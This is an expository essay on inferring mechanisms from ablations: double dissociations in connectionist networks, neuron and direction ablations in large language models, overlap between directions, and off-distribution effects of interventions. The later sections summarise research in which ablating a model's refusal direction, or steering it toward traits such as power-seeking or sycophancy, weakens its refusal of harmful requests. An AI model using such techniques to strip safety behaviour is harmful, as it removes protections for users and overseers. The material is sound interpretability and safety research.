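The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Forward connections from spelling toward meaning produced a first approximation of the meaning, and a loop of connections between the meaning units and a layer of "clean-up" units then refined it. Every connection took part in processing both concrete words, such as "dog", and abstract ones, such as "fact". But concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network developed a stronger clean-up for them. Davies reports that removing 20 percent of the forward connections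 severely impaired the reading of abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact, while removing 70 percent of the clean-up connections had the opposite effect.

Some patients read concrete words better than abstract words, and others show the reverse. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria) describes one patient who reads 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract words, and another who reads 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract words. Plaut's network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although the standard inference from these patients would be that the brain does.

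Invented numbers show how simple the explanation is. Suppose each percent of forward connections lost costs 3 points on abstract words and 1 on concrete words, while each percent of clean-up connections lost costs 0.3 points on abstract words and 1 on concrete words. Starting from 100:

| | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of forward connections lost | 40 | 80 |
| 70% of clean-up connections lost | 79 | 30 |

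The two columns cross over, as a double dissociation requires, even though both kinds of word depend on both pathways. The less affected score also falls, by 20 points in one case and 21 in the other, which reveals the shared dependence. An experimenter who sees such losses in a language model should suspect that the two tasks rely on the same mechanisms to different degrees. This explanation is much harder to defend if neither the less affected score nor the margin behind it changes.

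In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (2024), Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson repeated the experiment with a simpler network. It had only two sets of units, one for spelling and one for meaning, with connections from the spelling units to the meaning units and among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and randomly removed 10 to 80 percent of one kind of connection. Damage to the spelling-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more.

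In the first result, damage to a single set of connections produced a double dissociation, which challenges the standard inference more strongly than lesions in two places do. However, Malharin and colleagues counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word, without checking whether the difference was larger than chance. They also scored each word by the distance between the correct pattern of meaning features and the pattern the network produced. A word with many features can end up further from its target than a word with few, so severe damage could look worse for concrete words partly because they have more features.

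Random damage can produce opposite deficits simply because its effects vary. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route as the two tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later study by Plunkett and Bandelow that shows how long the tails are. They trained a network on plurals and past tenses, and then made 13,720 damaged copies, each lacking a random 1 percent of its connections. They called an ability intact if it kept at least 95 percent of its original performance, and impaired if it kept 50 percent or less. By this standard, 126 copies had intact regular verbs and impaired irregular ones. One copy had the reverse. The chance that two copies drawn at random form a double dissociation is therefore

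2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

That is tiny, but a researcher who searched all 13,720 copies for a double dissociation would have found one. A language model has far more directions than that to test. In the earlier example, where random ablations changed A and B independently, the gap between the two changes had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Among 1,000 random directions, one would typically hurt A about 18 points more than B, and another would hurt B about 18 points more than A. Retesting those two on new prompts would expose any part of the gap that was due to sampling error. Any gap that remained still wouldn't establish separate modules, because a random direction can have a larger real effect on one task than on another without being part of a module for either.

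### Whether the effect survives in larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that many such results come from using small networks. In a small network, one hidden unit's contribution to an output may exceed the total from all units, because other units partly cancel it. Removing that unit then changes the output greatly, and the damage can spare any one task more than the others, so single units are in effect acting as modules. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same mappings, and found many of these oversized contributions with 30 units but very few with 100.

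As Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones because of how networks learn. Training pushes the output for each item past the threshold for a correct answer. Items that follow a common rule cross the threshold sooner and end up further past it, because what the network learns from one also helps with the others. Damage pulls all outputs back toward the threshold, so irregular items fail first and regular ones last. Bullinaria reports in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that removing units, removing connections, shrinking all the weights and adding noise to them had very similar effects. If every kind of damage makes items fail in the same order, no second lesion will produce the reverse pattern, in which regular items fail first.

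Plaut's network seems to contradict this, but Bullinaria thinks the two sides disagree only about the word "module". Plaut's two sets of connections contribute to concrete and abstract words in different degrees, so one would expect damage to them to produce opposite deficits. Whether the sets count as modules depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor requires modules to be innate and closed to outside information, while the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart requires neither. Bullinaria suggests, half seriously, that everyone should stop using the word. Bullinaria's view of the disagreement seems right for Plaut's results, though it means accepting that a double dissociation between two kinds of word need not imply a separate mechanism for each.

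Bullinaria also found an exception to the earlier conclusion, a double dissociation with a cross-over in a fully distributed network. The network learned regular and irregular items, with the irregular ones about 30 times as frequent. Frequency protected the irregular items from damage and regularity protected the regular ones, but the two kinds of protection weakened at different rates. Bullinaria could therefore obtain the double dissociation by choosing both the amount of damage and whether to remove units or connections. This took careful balancing, but irregular words in real languages do tend to be frequent, since rare ones drop out or become regular, so the balance may not be very artificial.

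A language model's billions of weights don't guarantee that it avoids the problem of small networks, which depends on how large the removed contribution is relative to the total. In a typical large network, no single part contributes much. But a direction found by contrasting two sets of prompts may supply most of the input that some later component uses, and researchers often choose such a direction because removing it has a large effect.

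### Inference to the best explanation

On Davies's account, a double dissociation is evidence like any other, and researchers infer the best available explanation from it. The simulations added to the possible explanations. Plaut's network would have refuted the method if the method had rested entirely on Teuber's claim that researchers needed a double dissociation for "conclusive proof" of separate functions. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never relied on such a rule of proof, or at least that it is hard to find one who clearly endorsed it. As early as 1968, Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out that separate functions don't follow logically from a double dissociation.

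A double dissociation can also arise without separate mechanisms. Two tasks may use overlapping systems, each with a few parts that the other doesn't use. They may share all their parts but need them in different proportions, as in Plaut's network. Or the system may be a continuum with no distinct parts. In Shallice's example, two patients have blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the center of vision but not at 15, while the other sees well at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but nobody thinks the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. The continuum case deserves attention in language models because directions also form a continuum, in which two directions can differ by any angle.

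Davies puts the inference in terms of probability. Let S be the hypothesis that two tasks have separate mechanisms, C the hypothesis that they have a common one, and D the observed double dissociation. Then by Bayes' theorem

P(S given D) / P(C given D) = [P(D given S) / P(D given C)] × [P(S) / P(C)]

The first ratio on the right measures how strongly the evidence favors separate mechanisms, and the second is the odds before the evidence. If the initial odds of separate mechanisms are 1 to 4 and D is 20 times as probable under S as under C, the odds become 5 to 1. If D is only 3 times as probable, they become 3 to 4, and a common mechanism is still more likely.

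Plunkett and Bandelow's 1.3 in a million is an estimate of P(D given C) for one network and one kind of damage. It is low, but the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the probability of D in a network with two routes to P(D given C). Davies suggests training a two-route network and damaging it in the same way to estimate the first probability. The imbalance in Plunkett and Bandelow's result is also informative, because one kind of deficit was 126 times as common as the other, whereas damage to two separate routes should give a more even split. In a language model, experimenters can estimate P(D given C) by removing many pairs of random directions and counting how often the two tasks dissociate in opposite ways.

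The absence of a double dissociation is harder to interpret and is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. As Davies notes, a theory that posits two mechanisms doesn't predict that any particular kind of damage will separate them. In the brain, the two mechanisms might be so close together that every stroke damages both. In a language model, they might both read the same few directions.

Chater is more pessimistic than Davies. He concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, so each case has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence. In practice the two positions are close, because both require asking what else could have produced a given result and how likely that was.

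### Neurons in large language models

The largest body of evidence of this kind from language models is about neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in reasoning about physical objects, and 9 in reasoning about people. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

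Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". For every MLP neuron, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activity between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. A neuron gets a high score only if its activity differs between the prompts and it influences the answer. They took the top 0.1 percent for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

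The next step was to ablate the neurons for one task while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. The researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The drops for each domain were as follows:

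| Domain | Its own neurons, its own tasks | Its own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning raises the average of 25.9 points considerably, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs and its drop is the largest. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points, which is still much larger than the 2.4 points across domains.

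The double dissociation between language and the other domains is convincing. Removing the language neurons lowers scores on language tasks by 20.4 points and barely affects other tasks, while removing the other groups of neurons lowers language scores by 0.4 points. The models' writing also fits this pattern, since they made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason without the language neurons, and reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences without the physical neurons.

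The case for social reasoning is weaker. Its differences point the same way but aren't significant (p = .074 and .146). The drop of 3.7 points is also an average over the neurons of three other domains. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons could cut social scores by 8 points, as much as ablating social neurons does, and the average would still be 3.7 if the other two kinds had much smaller effects. The averages can't exclude this, but there is other evidence for the division. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many neurons they shared, without using the labels, they largely recovered the four domains.

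Tasks overlap less than the word "module" might suggest. Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number that either uses, and found an overlap of 12.9 percent within domains and 3.0 percent across them. If the sets are equal in size, two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23 percent of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share roughly 6 percent. Tasks in the same domain therefore mostly use different top neurons, but even tasks in different domains share far more than the 0.1 percent or so expected by chance.

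Selectivity also depends on how many neurons are removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, removing the top 0.05 percent of neurons caused a within-domain drop 12.9 times the cross-domain drop. Removing the top 5 percent lowered that ratio to 2.6, with a cross-domain drop of 16.6 points. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specific to its domain, much more so than the many neurons that matter a little.

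The size of the drop also depends on the replacement values. A neuron given its value from the other prompt is "actively misleading" the model, as Han and colleagues put it, because that value belongs to a different answer. When they used each neuron's average activity instead, the within-domain drop in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Within-domain drops still exceeded cross-domain ones. But the smaller drops are closer to what the model loses without these neurons, since the larger ones mostly reflect how strongly the neurons can push it toward a wrong answer.

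Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. A model might use the same neurons for them because they look alike. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-2, an early model that represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 had the division between language and everything else but not the divisions among the kinds of reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary doesn't explain those divisions in the six large models, although GPT-2 differs from them in many other ways. Further controls for similarity in meaning also supported this conclusion.

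Earlier studies had found parts of this pattern. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a contrast borrowed from brain imaging to locate neurons that respond selectively to language, and confirmed that language tasks depend on them. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues (2026) found some separation between formal language skills, such as grammar and word meaning, and functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. All three studies found at least some separation between language and other abilities, but the evidence for divisions within reasoning comes mainly from Han and colleagues.

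### What a double dissociation between directions would take

This reasoning does not automatically carry over to directions. An active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector usually has components along many directions. If two tasks depend on separate sets of neurons, both sets can still write along the same direction, and removing it may impair both tasks. If the same neurons serve both tasks, they can write along two directions, and removing each in turn might still give a double dissociation.

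To test two abilities for opposite dissociations, an experimenter would first estimate a direction for each, r1 and r2, from prompts for that ability. The experimenter would then measure both abilities on new prompts in the intact model and in each ablated model. Both ablations should cover the same layers at the same strength, and performance on each ability should differ significantly between the two ablated models. Repeating the test with pairs of random directions, whose ablation removes as much of the activation as ablating r1 and r2 does, would show how often disturbance alone produces such a result.

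Showing that a task was spared takes more data than showing that it was impaired. With the invented scores at the start of this section, and separate questions for each condition, 40 questions per task would be enough to make the drop in A from 90 to 50 obvious. B went from 90 to 89 when r1 was removed. With 400 questions per task, the 90 percent interval for that change would run from -4.6 to 2.6 points, just inside bounds of ±5 points. With 100 questions, it would run from about -8 to 6, and the experimenter could claim two impairments but not a double dissociation.

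Arithmetic and translation are a good pair of abilities to test because both have right answers and there is no obvious reason why being better at one should make a model worse at the other. Caution and compliance are a poor choice unless the experimenter adds conditions and looks for a reversed association.

Kim and colleagues' study of theory of mind and ratings of mind has the first half of such a design. They also computed a direction for correct theory-of-mind answers in Llama-3-8B, and removing it would be a natural second half. Suppose that removing it lowered theory-of-mind scores and left the ratings unchanged. A single process could still explain both results if the intact model's ratings were close to zero and its theory-of-mind scores close to their maximum. Strengthening the model's representation of minds could then raise only the ratings, and weakening it could lower only the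 scores. Low ratings are plausible for chatbots, given how developers train them. Ratings of humans would be a better test because they start higher. If a single process were responsible, the second ablation should lower them along with the theory-of-mind scores.

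## Overlap between directions

Estimated directions are seldom exactly at right angles, so ablating one usually removes part of another. A test with two directions assumes that this doesn't happen. If ablating one direction also changes the behavior associated with the other, the reason may be only that the two directions overlap.

Researchers usually measure overlap by cosine similarity, which Kim and colleagues used to compare directions in a base model and a chat model. For two vectors p and q,

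cos(p, q) = (p·q) / (|p| |q|)

For unit vectors, this is simply the dot product.

### How much an ablation removes along another direction

Let v and r be unit vectors with cosine c, and suppose that an activation consists of an amount a of v and an amount b of r:

x = av + br

A component that reads along v computes v·x. Since v·v = 1 and v·r = c,

v·x = a + bc

Ablating r subtracts r(r·x), where r·x = ac + b. The reading along v is then

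v·x' = a + bc - c(ac + b) = a(1 - c²)

With a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.3, the reading falls from 2.5 to 0.91, a loss of 64 percent. If b were 0, it would fall only from 1 to 0.91. Removing r can therefore greatly reduce the reading even when the cosine is small, if the activation has a large component along r. In general, the reading falls by c(r·x), whatever else the activation contains. The side effect therefore depends on the value of r·x on the prompts used to test for it. If the direction for formality has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for law, removing the formality direction may hardly affect legal questions in plain English but greatly affect questions that quote from contracts.

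An ablation can greatly lower the reading without destroying much information. For example, two questions with b = 5, one about law (a = 1) and one not (a = 0), have readings of 2.5 and 1.5 before the ablation and 0.91 and 0 after it, so the gap between them shrinks only from 1 to 0.91. But a component that responds only to readings above 2 would stop responding to the legal question. The model would then respond to legal questions as it does to other questions, even though its activations still distinguished the two almost as well as before.

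The side effect also depends on which direction the later components read. At that layer, a component that reads along v - cr, the part of v at right angles to r, receives a(1 - c²) both before and after the ablation. A difference in means gives the direction along which average activations differ between two sets of prompts, which may not be a direction that any head or MLP reads. Two estimated directions can therefore overlap without the ablation having any side effect.

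### Where the overlap comes from

Sometimes the prompts cause the overlap, as in the earlier example of the legal letters. Besides topic, prompts may unintentionally differ in writing style or length, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also lists syntax, answer format and the framing of the task. Two directions will overlap if both sets of prompts have the same unintended difference.

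Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how misleading this can be. They tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". A small Llama model labeled every pair an entailment and missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. Yuan and Vlachos then added the difference between its mean activations on successes and failures to a late layer while it processed contradictions. Accuracy on these rose to 100 percent, which could be mistaken for a repair of the model's reasoning.

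However, success and failure lined up almost perfectly with the two answer labels, so the vector mostly represented a preference for the answer "contradiction". When Yuan and Vlachos added it on rules that the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent because the model reported contradictions that weren't there. This side effect shows only that the two kinds of inference share a set of answers, though on its own it could be mistaken for evidence that they share a mechanism. Trivia questions would not have exposed the problem, because their answers don't use those labels.

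Overlap can also arise because two concepts go together in the world. Suppose that a model represents law and formality along two directions at right angles, and that each concept adds 1 along its direction when it is present. If 90 percent of the legal prompts are formal but only 50 percent of the others are, the difference in means is 1 along the law direction plus 0.4 along the formality direction. The cosine between this estimate and the formality direction is

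0.4 / √(1² + 0.4²) = 0.37

The estimate overlaps with formality, although the model itself keeps the two concepts apart.

In other cases, the model's own directions overlap. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction, in which a few yes-or-no concepts determine each word. When training covered too few kinds of context, the shift in representation for one concept depended on whether another was present. A wider range of contexts separated the directions. Concepts that seldom occur apart in the training data might therefore end up with partly shared directions. With enough dimensions, however, the directions for the simulated concepts were nearly at right angles even when the concepts were statistically dependent. The directions for different concepts in Llama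 2 were also nearly at right angles.

New prompts help to tell these cases apart. If the overlap came from a quirk of one prompt set, such as its template, it should disappear when someone else writes a new set. But if the concepts go together in the world, the overlap will keep appearing in ordinary samples of text, so the experimenter needs a balanced set, with as many casual legal texts as formal ones and the same mix for other topics. If the overlap remains after balancing, it probably comes from the model rather than the prompts, although the sets may still differ in some way nobody thought to balance.

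### Removing the shared part

Even if two directions do overlap in the model, the overlap may not be what causes the side effect. To find out, an experimenter can ablate only the part of r at right angles to v, which as a unit vector is

u = (r - cv) / √(1 - c²)

Ablating u doesn't change the reading along v at that layer. In the earlier example, the reading along v stays at 2.5, while the reading along r falls from 5.3 to 0.75. If the intended effect remains and the side effect disappears, the shared part was responsible for the side effect. If the side effect remains, the overlap at that layer can't explain it. If both effects disappear, the model may have relied on the shared part for both behaviors.

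Two studies from the Technical University of Munich applied similar reasoning to steering vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. None of these traits is explicitly about refusal, but steering toward them changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests. With one kind of adversarial prompt, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation in this change in five of the models, but only 2 percent in the smallest.

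When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, the side effect shrank by only about 15 to 25 percent in those five models, even though its strong correlation with the cosine suggests that the overlap caused it. They propose that the vectors may also overlap with other directions that affect refusal, or that later layers may write the refusal component back into the residual stream.

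Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove from steering vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) in three models. For each vector, they searched for a single direction whose removal would restore safety while preserving the vector's intended effect and not making the model refuse more harmless requests. The corrected vectors left average safety close to that of the unsteered model or better, including on kinds of adversarial prompt not used in the search. On average, they kept 88 percent of their intended effect in one model and slightly more than 100 percent in the other two.

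This is good evidence that the trait and the loss of safety depended largely on different parts of each vector. But the separation is less surprising than it sounds, because a vector can be split into two perpendicular parts in endless ways, and the search could select any of them. In the two Qwen models, average safety ended up better than without steering. Removing a harmful part should at most restore the original level of safety, so the rest of the vector probably strengthened refusal.

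Li and Kasneci also call the harmful part "tightly entangled" with the intended effect. When they dropped the requirement to preserve that effect in a test on Llama, the corrected vector pushed the trait in the wrong direction. The split does not show whether the harmful part came from the prompts or from the model's own representation of the trait.

### Why right angles do not establish independence

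If v and r are at right angles, c is 0 and ablating r doesn't change the reading along v at the point of ablation. It can still change the reading in later layers, because they compute their updates from the altered activation, and an MLP that reads along r may write along v. For example, ablating r in layer 10 can weaken the reading along v in layer 20.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction from a difference in means, then used optimization to find a second direction, at right angles to the first, that also influenced refusal. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation in every layer. Ablating either direction changed how strongly later activations represented the other.

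They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x_l be the normal activation at layer l, and let x_l(μ) be the activation when μ is ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l(μ), λ) and cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l(λ), μ)

For two directions to be independent, ablating either must not change how strongly the activations represent the other, as measured by cosine. This is nearly impossible to satisfy exactly, because removing a direction shortens the activation and so slightly raises its cosine with directions at right angles to the one removed. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with a penalty on changes in these cosines, and found several that barely affected one another but still influenced refusal.

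They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. That may be right, but their penalty covered only the last token of harmful instructions, so the directions could still affect each other at other tokens or on other prompts. Even complete representational independence between the directions would not show that the components writing along them are independent.

Angles are also somewhat arbitrary. A model computes token probabilities from the dot products of its final activation with each token's vector. Multiplying all the token vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every dot product unchanged. Unlike a rotation, this can change angles. For example, a matrix that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces a right angle to 45 degrees. Jiang and colleagues point out that the training objective therefore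 doesn't determine the angles. Their analysis suggests that gradient descent still tends to put unrelated concepts nearly at right angles, which may explain why cosines are often informative.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well the cosines between directions predict side effects across 67 behaviors in three models. They steered each model toward one behavior at a time and had another model score the answers for all 67. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Cosines explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23 percent.

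Overlap is symmetric, so adding a multiple of r changes the reading along v by the same amount as adding that multiple of v changes the reading along r. But Ong and colleagues found that side effects often depend on which behavior is steered. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both results.

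Ong and colleagues also found that a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effects on refusal, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. The two studies used different steering vectors and prompts, so cosine may predict these effects only in some settings. Many of the side effects were also related, and a single pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64 percent of the variance. Many side effects may therefore come largely from one change in how a model writes.

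### Refusal and moral judgment

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether refusal depends on what a model knows about right and wrong by ablating the refusal direction in several open models and giving them 48 forced-choice moral scenarios. In OLMo-3-7B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73 after the ablation. The average cosine between the refusal direction and directions for moral content was only 0.06, so we would expect a small effect. In the earlier example, where b is five times a, a cosine of 0.06 would lower the reading from 1.3 to about 1.0, instead of from 2.5 to 0.91.

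With 48 scenarios, the change from 0.75 to 0.73 is a difference of one correct answer. Reblitz-Richardson also reports a comparison in which OLMo's accuracy rose to 0.79 under the same ablation. The result is good evidence against a large loss of moral judgment, but little evidence for or against a small one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of ablation lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, or from 36 correct answers to 29. The 95 percent interval for the loss is 6 to 25 points. Ablating random directions of matched strength left accuracy at about 0.747. At half strength, the original ablation reduced the number of correct answers by 4 but didn't change how often the model refused, so the loss of moral judgment doesn't seem to result from refusing less.

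The cosines do not reflect this difference between the models. Reblitz-Richardson also estimated a direction for approving or disapproving judgments, at the token where the model is about to answer. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, so the overlap was smaller in Llama, which had the larger side effect. Both values are low for that token, where activations vary along few dimensions. Among random directions with the same pattern of variation, about one in twenty cosines exceeds 0.41 in OLMo and 0.51 in Llama. If all directions in a 4,096-dimensional space were equally likely, a typical cosine would be about 0.012.

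In another experiment on OLMo, ablating the judgment direction made the model refuse 12 percentage points more often than ablating random directions did (95 percent interval 6 to 19). Ablating the refusal direction in the same way, however, changed judgment accuracy by less than 1 point relative to random directions (95 percent interval -1.8 to 3.3). Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment feeds into refusal or the judgment direction merely lies close to whatever controls refusal.

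To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of a model's internal state from one run into another, a method called interchange. The two runs used closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. Copying the whole state at the relevant point shifts the model's refusal and judgment signals toward those of the other request. Copying only the part along the moral directions shows how much of each shift depends on moral content.

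In OLMo, the moral part reproduced 66 percent of the shift in judgment but only 24 percent of the shift in refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79 and 85 percent. Llama was tested at layer 12, and the contrast is smaller when OLMo is tested at the same layer, where its figures are 53 and 43 percent. Still, Llama's refusals appear to use much the same moral content as its judgments, which would explain why ablating its refusal direction damaged both.

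If two behaviors depend on the same direction at the same layer, they share a channel, so ablating that direction disrupts both, even if separate components produce their signals. Whether they also share a computation depends on those components. Interchange supplies part of the evidence by showing that both behaviors use the same content, but different heads and MLPs might still process it for each one. A low cosine can't rule out a shared computation, since refusal and judgment had little overlap in the Llama result but seem to draw on the same moral content.

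## Disturbance caused by the intervention itself

An ablation can change a behavior even if that behavior does not normally depend on the ablated direction. Removing an activation's component along that direction may leave an off-distribution activation, one unlike any the model normally produces. Later layers were never trained on such activations, so their response may be poor evidence of what they normally do.

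### Projecting to zero or to the mean

Suppose that ordinary prompts have a component of 10 ± 1 along the formality direction r (an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 1), and that formal prompts have a component of 14 ± 1. The usual ablation sets the component to 0 for every prompt, which is ten standard deviations below the average for ordinary prompts. An experimenter could instead set the component to the ordinary average, m = 10, by adding mr after the projection:

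x' = x - r(r·x) + mr

The two versions move the activations by very different distances:

| | Component before | Typical move, projecting to zero | Typical move, projecting to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10 ± 1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Formal prompts | 14 ± 1 | 14 | 4 |

Both versions set every prompt's component along r to the same value, so both remove the information that component carried. The resulting activations differ only by the constant vector 10r, so at the layer where the ablation is applied, projecting to zero has the same effect as projecting to the mean and then steering every activation by -10r. This is strong steering, since formal and ordinary prompts differ by only 4 along r, and it applies to ordinary prompts too. If a side effect appears when the component is set to 0 but not when it is set to 10, the shift probably caused it, and the side effect is not evidence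 that the model needed the information along r.

The ordinary average can be this far from zero because activations in language models share a large common mean, and r may point partly along it. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that projecting to zero altered ordinary answers more when the ablated direction overlapped more with this mean.

The model rescales the stream before each attention or MLP step, so the choice between projecting to zero and projecting to the mean also affects the part of the activation orthogonal to r. If that part has length 20, projecting to zero makes it 12 percent larger after rescaling for ordinary prompts and 22 percent larger for formal ones. Projecting to the mean leaves it almost unchanged for ordinary prompts and makes it 9 percent larger for formal ones. This rescaling could cause something like diaschisis, a change of function in an intact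 part.

### How later layers respond

Whether an unusual activation matters depends on the layers that use it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from normal activations from harmful ones. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and Wv = 0 for some vector v, then W(x + v) = Wx. Adding v may move the activation far from normal without changing that layer's output.

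Harmful departures can occur because networks contain thresholds. Grant and colleagues give the example of a circuit with three units, whose outputs are

u_1 = max(0, 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)

u_2 = max(0, x_2 - 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)

The circuit outputs "A" if any unit is above zero. In normal operation it receives only four activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) from class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) from class B. It classifies all four correctly, and u_3 is zero for each.

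The difference in means between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) changes the answer to "A", as expected if this were the direction for A. But u_1 and u_2 are still zero, and the answer changes only because the addition activates u_3, a unit that is not involved in recognizing A. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of normal class A activations, the effect disappeared.

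In the same circuit, projecting this direction out of the other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), leaves (0.33, 0.33, 1, 0.67). This makes u_1 equal to 0.17, so the circuit outputs "A". Removing the direction for A made the circuit classify a B activation as A because the activation had a negative component along that direction, and setting the component to zero increased it.

An intervention can also have effects that most tests miss. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third answer, C, which it normally gives only when a separate context signal exceeds 1. Once the intervention switches on u_3, a context signal of 0.8 is enough to produce C. With weaker signals, the output looks normal. An ablated language model could similarly pass every control test and still behave differently in contexts that nobody tested.

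Grant and colleagues tested whether three interventions produce unusual activations: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping part of an activation between inputs. In each case, the altered activations differed more from normal ones than normal ones differed from each other. None of the three is a directional ablation, but adding a difference in means, like directional ablation, moves activations along one direction.

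Grant and colleagues stress that a departure from normal activations doesn't make a study's conclusions wrong. They have no general test for whether a departure is harmful, since that depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. But in an artificial task, interventions that produced less normal activations also transferred less well to new classes, and the size of the departure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in transfer.

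### Choosing a replacement value

Zero and the mean are two of several values that an experimenter can put in place of the original component. All of these ablations have the form

x' = x - r(r·x) + wr

and differ in the choice of w:

| Ablation | Replacement value w | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model do with no component along r? |
| Mean | The average over some set of prompts | What does it do if every prompt looks average along r? |
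| Resample | The component from another prompt, chosen at random | What does it do if the component is realistic but unrelated to the prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's outputs least | How well can it do without information from r? |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. They argue that an ablation can harm performance in two ways. The first, deletion, removes the information that the component carried. The second, spoofing, inserts false information through the replacement value, so that the model treats the input as a different one or processes it in a way it never processed any input in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

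They measured both effects in GPT-2 Small by ablating one attention head or MLP at a time. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting the zero rather than from losing the information. These figures are for whole components in a small, old model, and the share could be quite different for a single direction.

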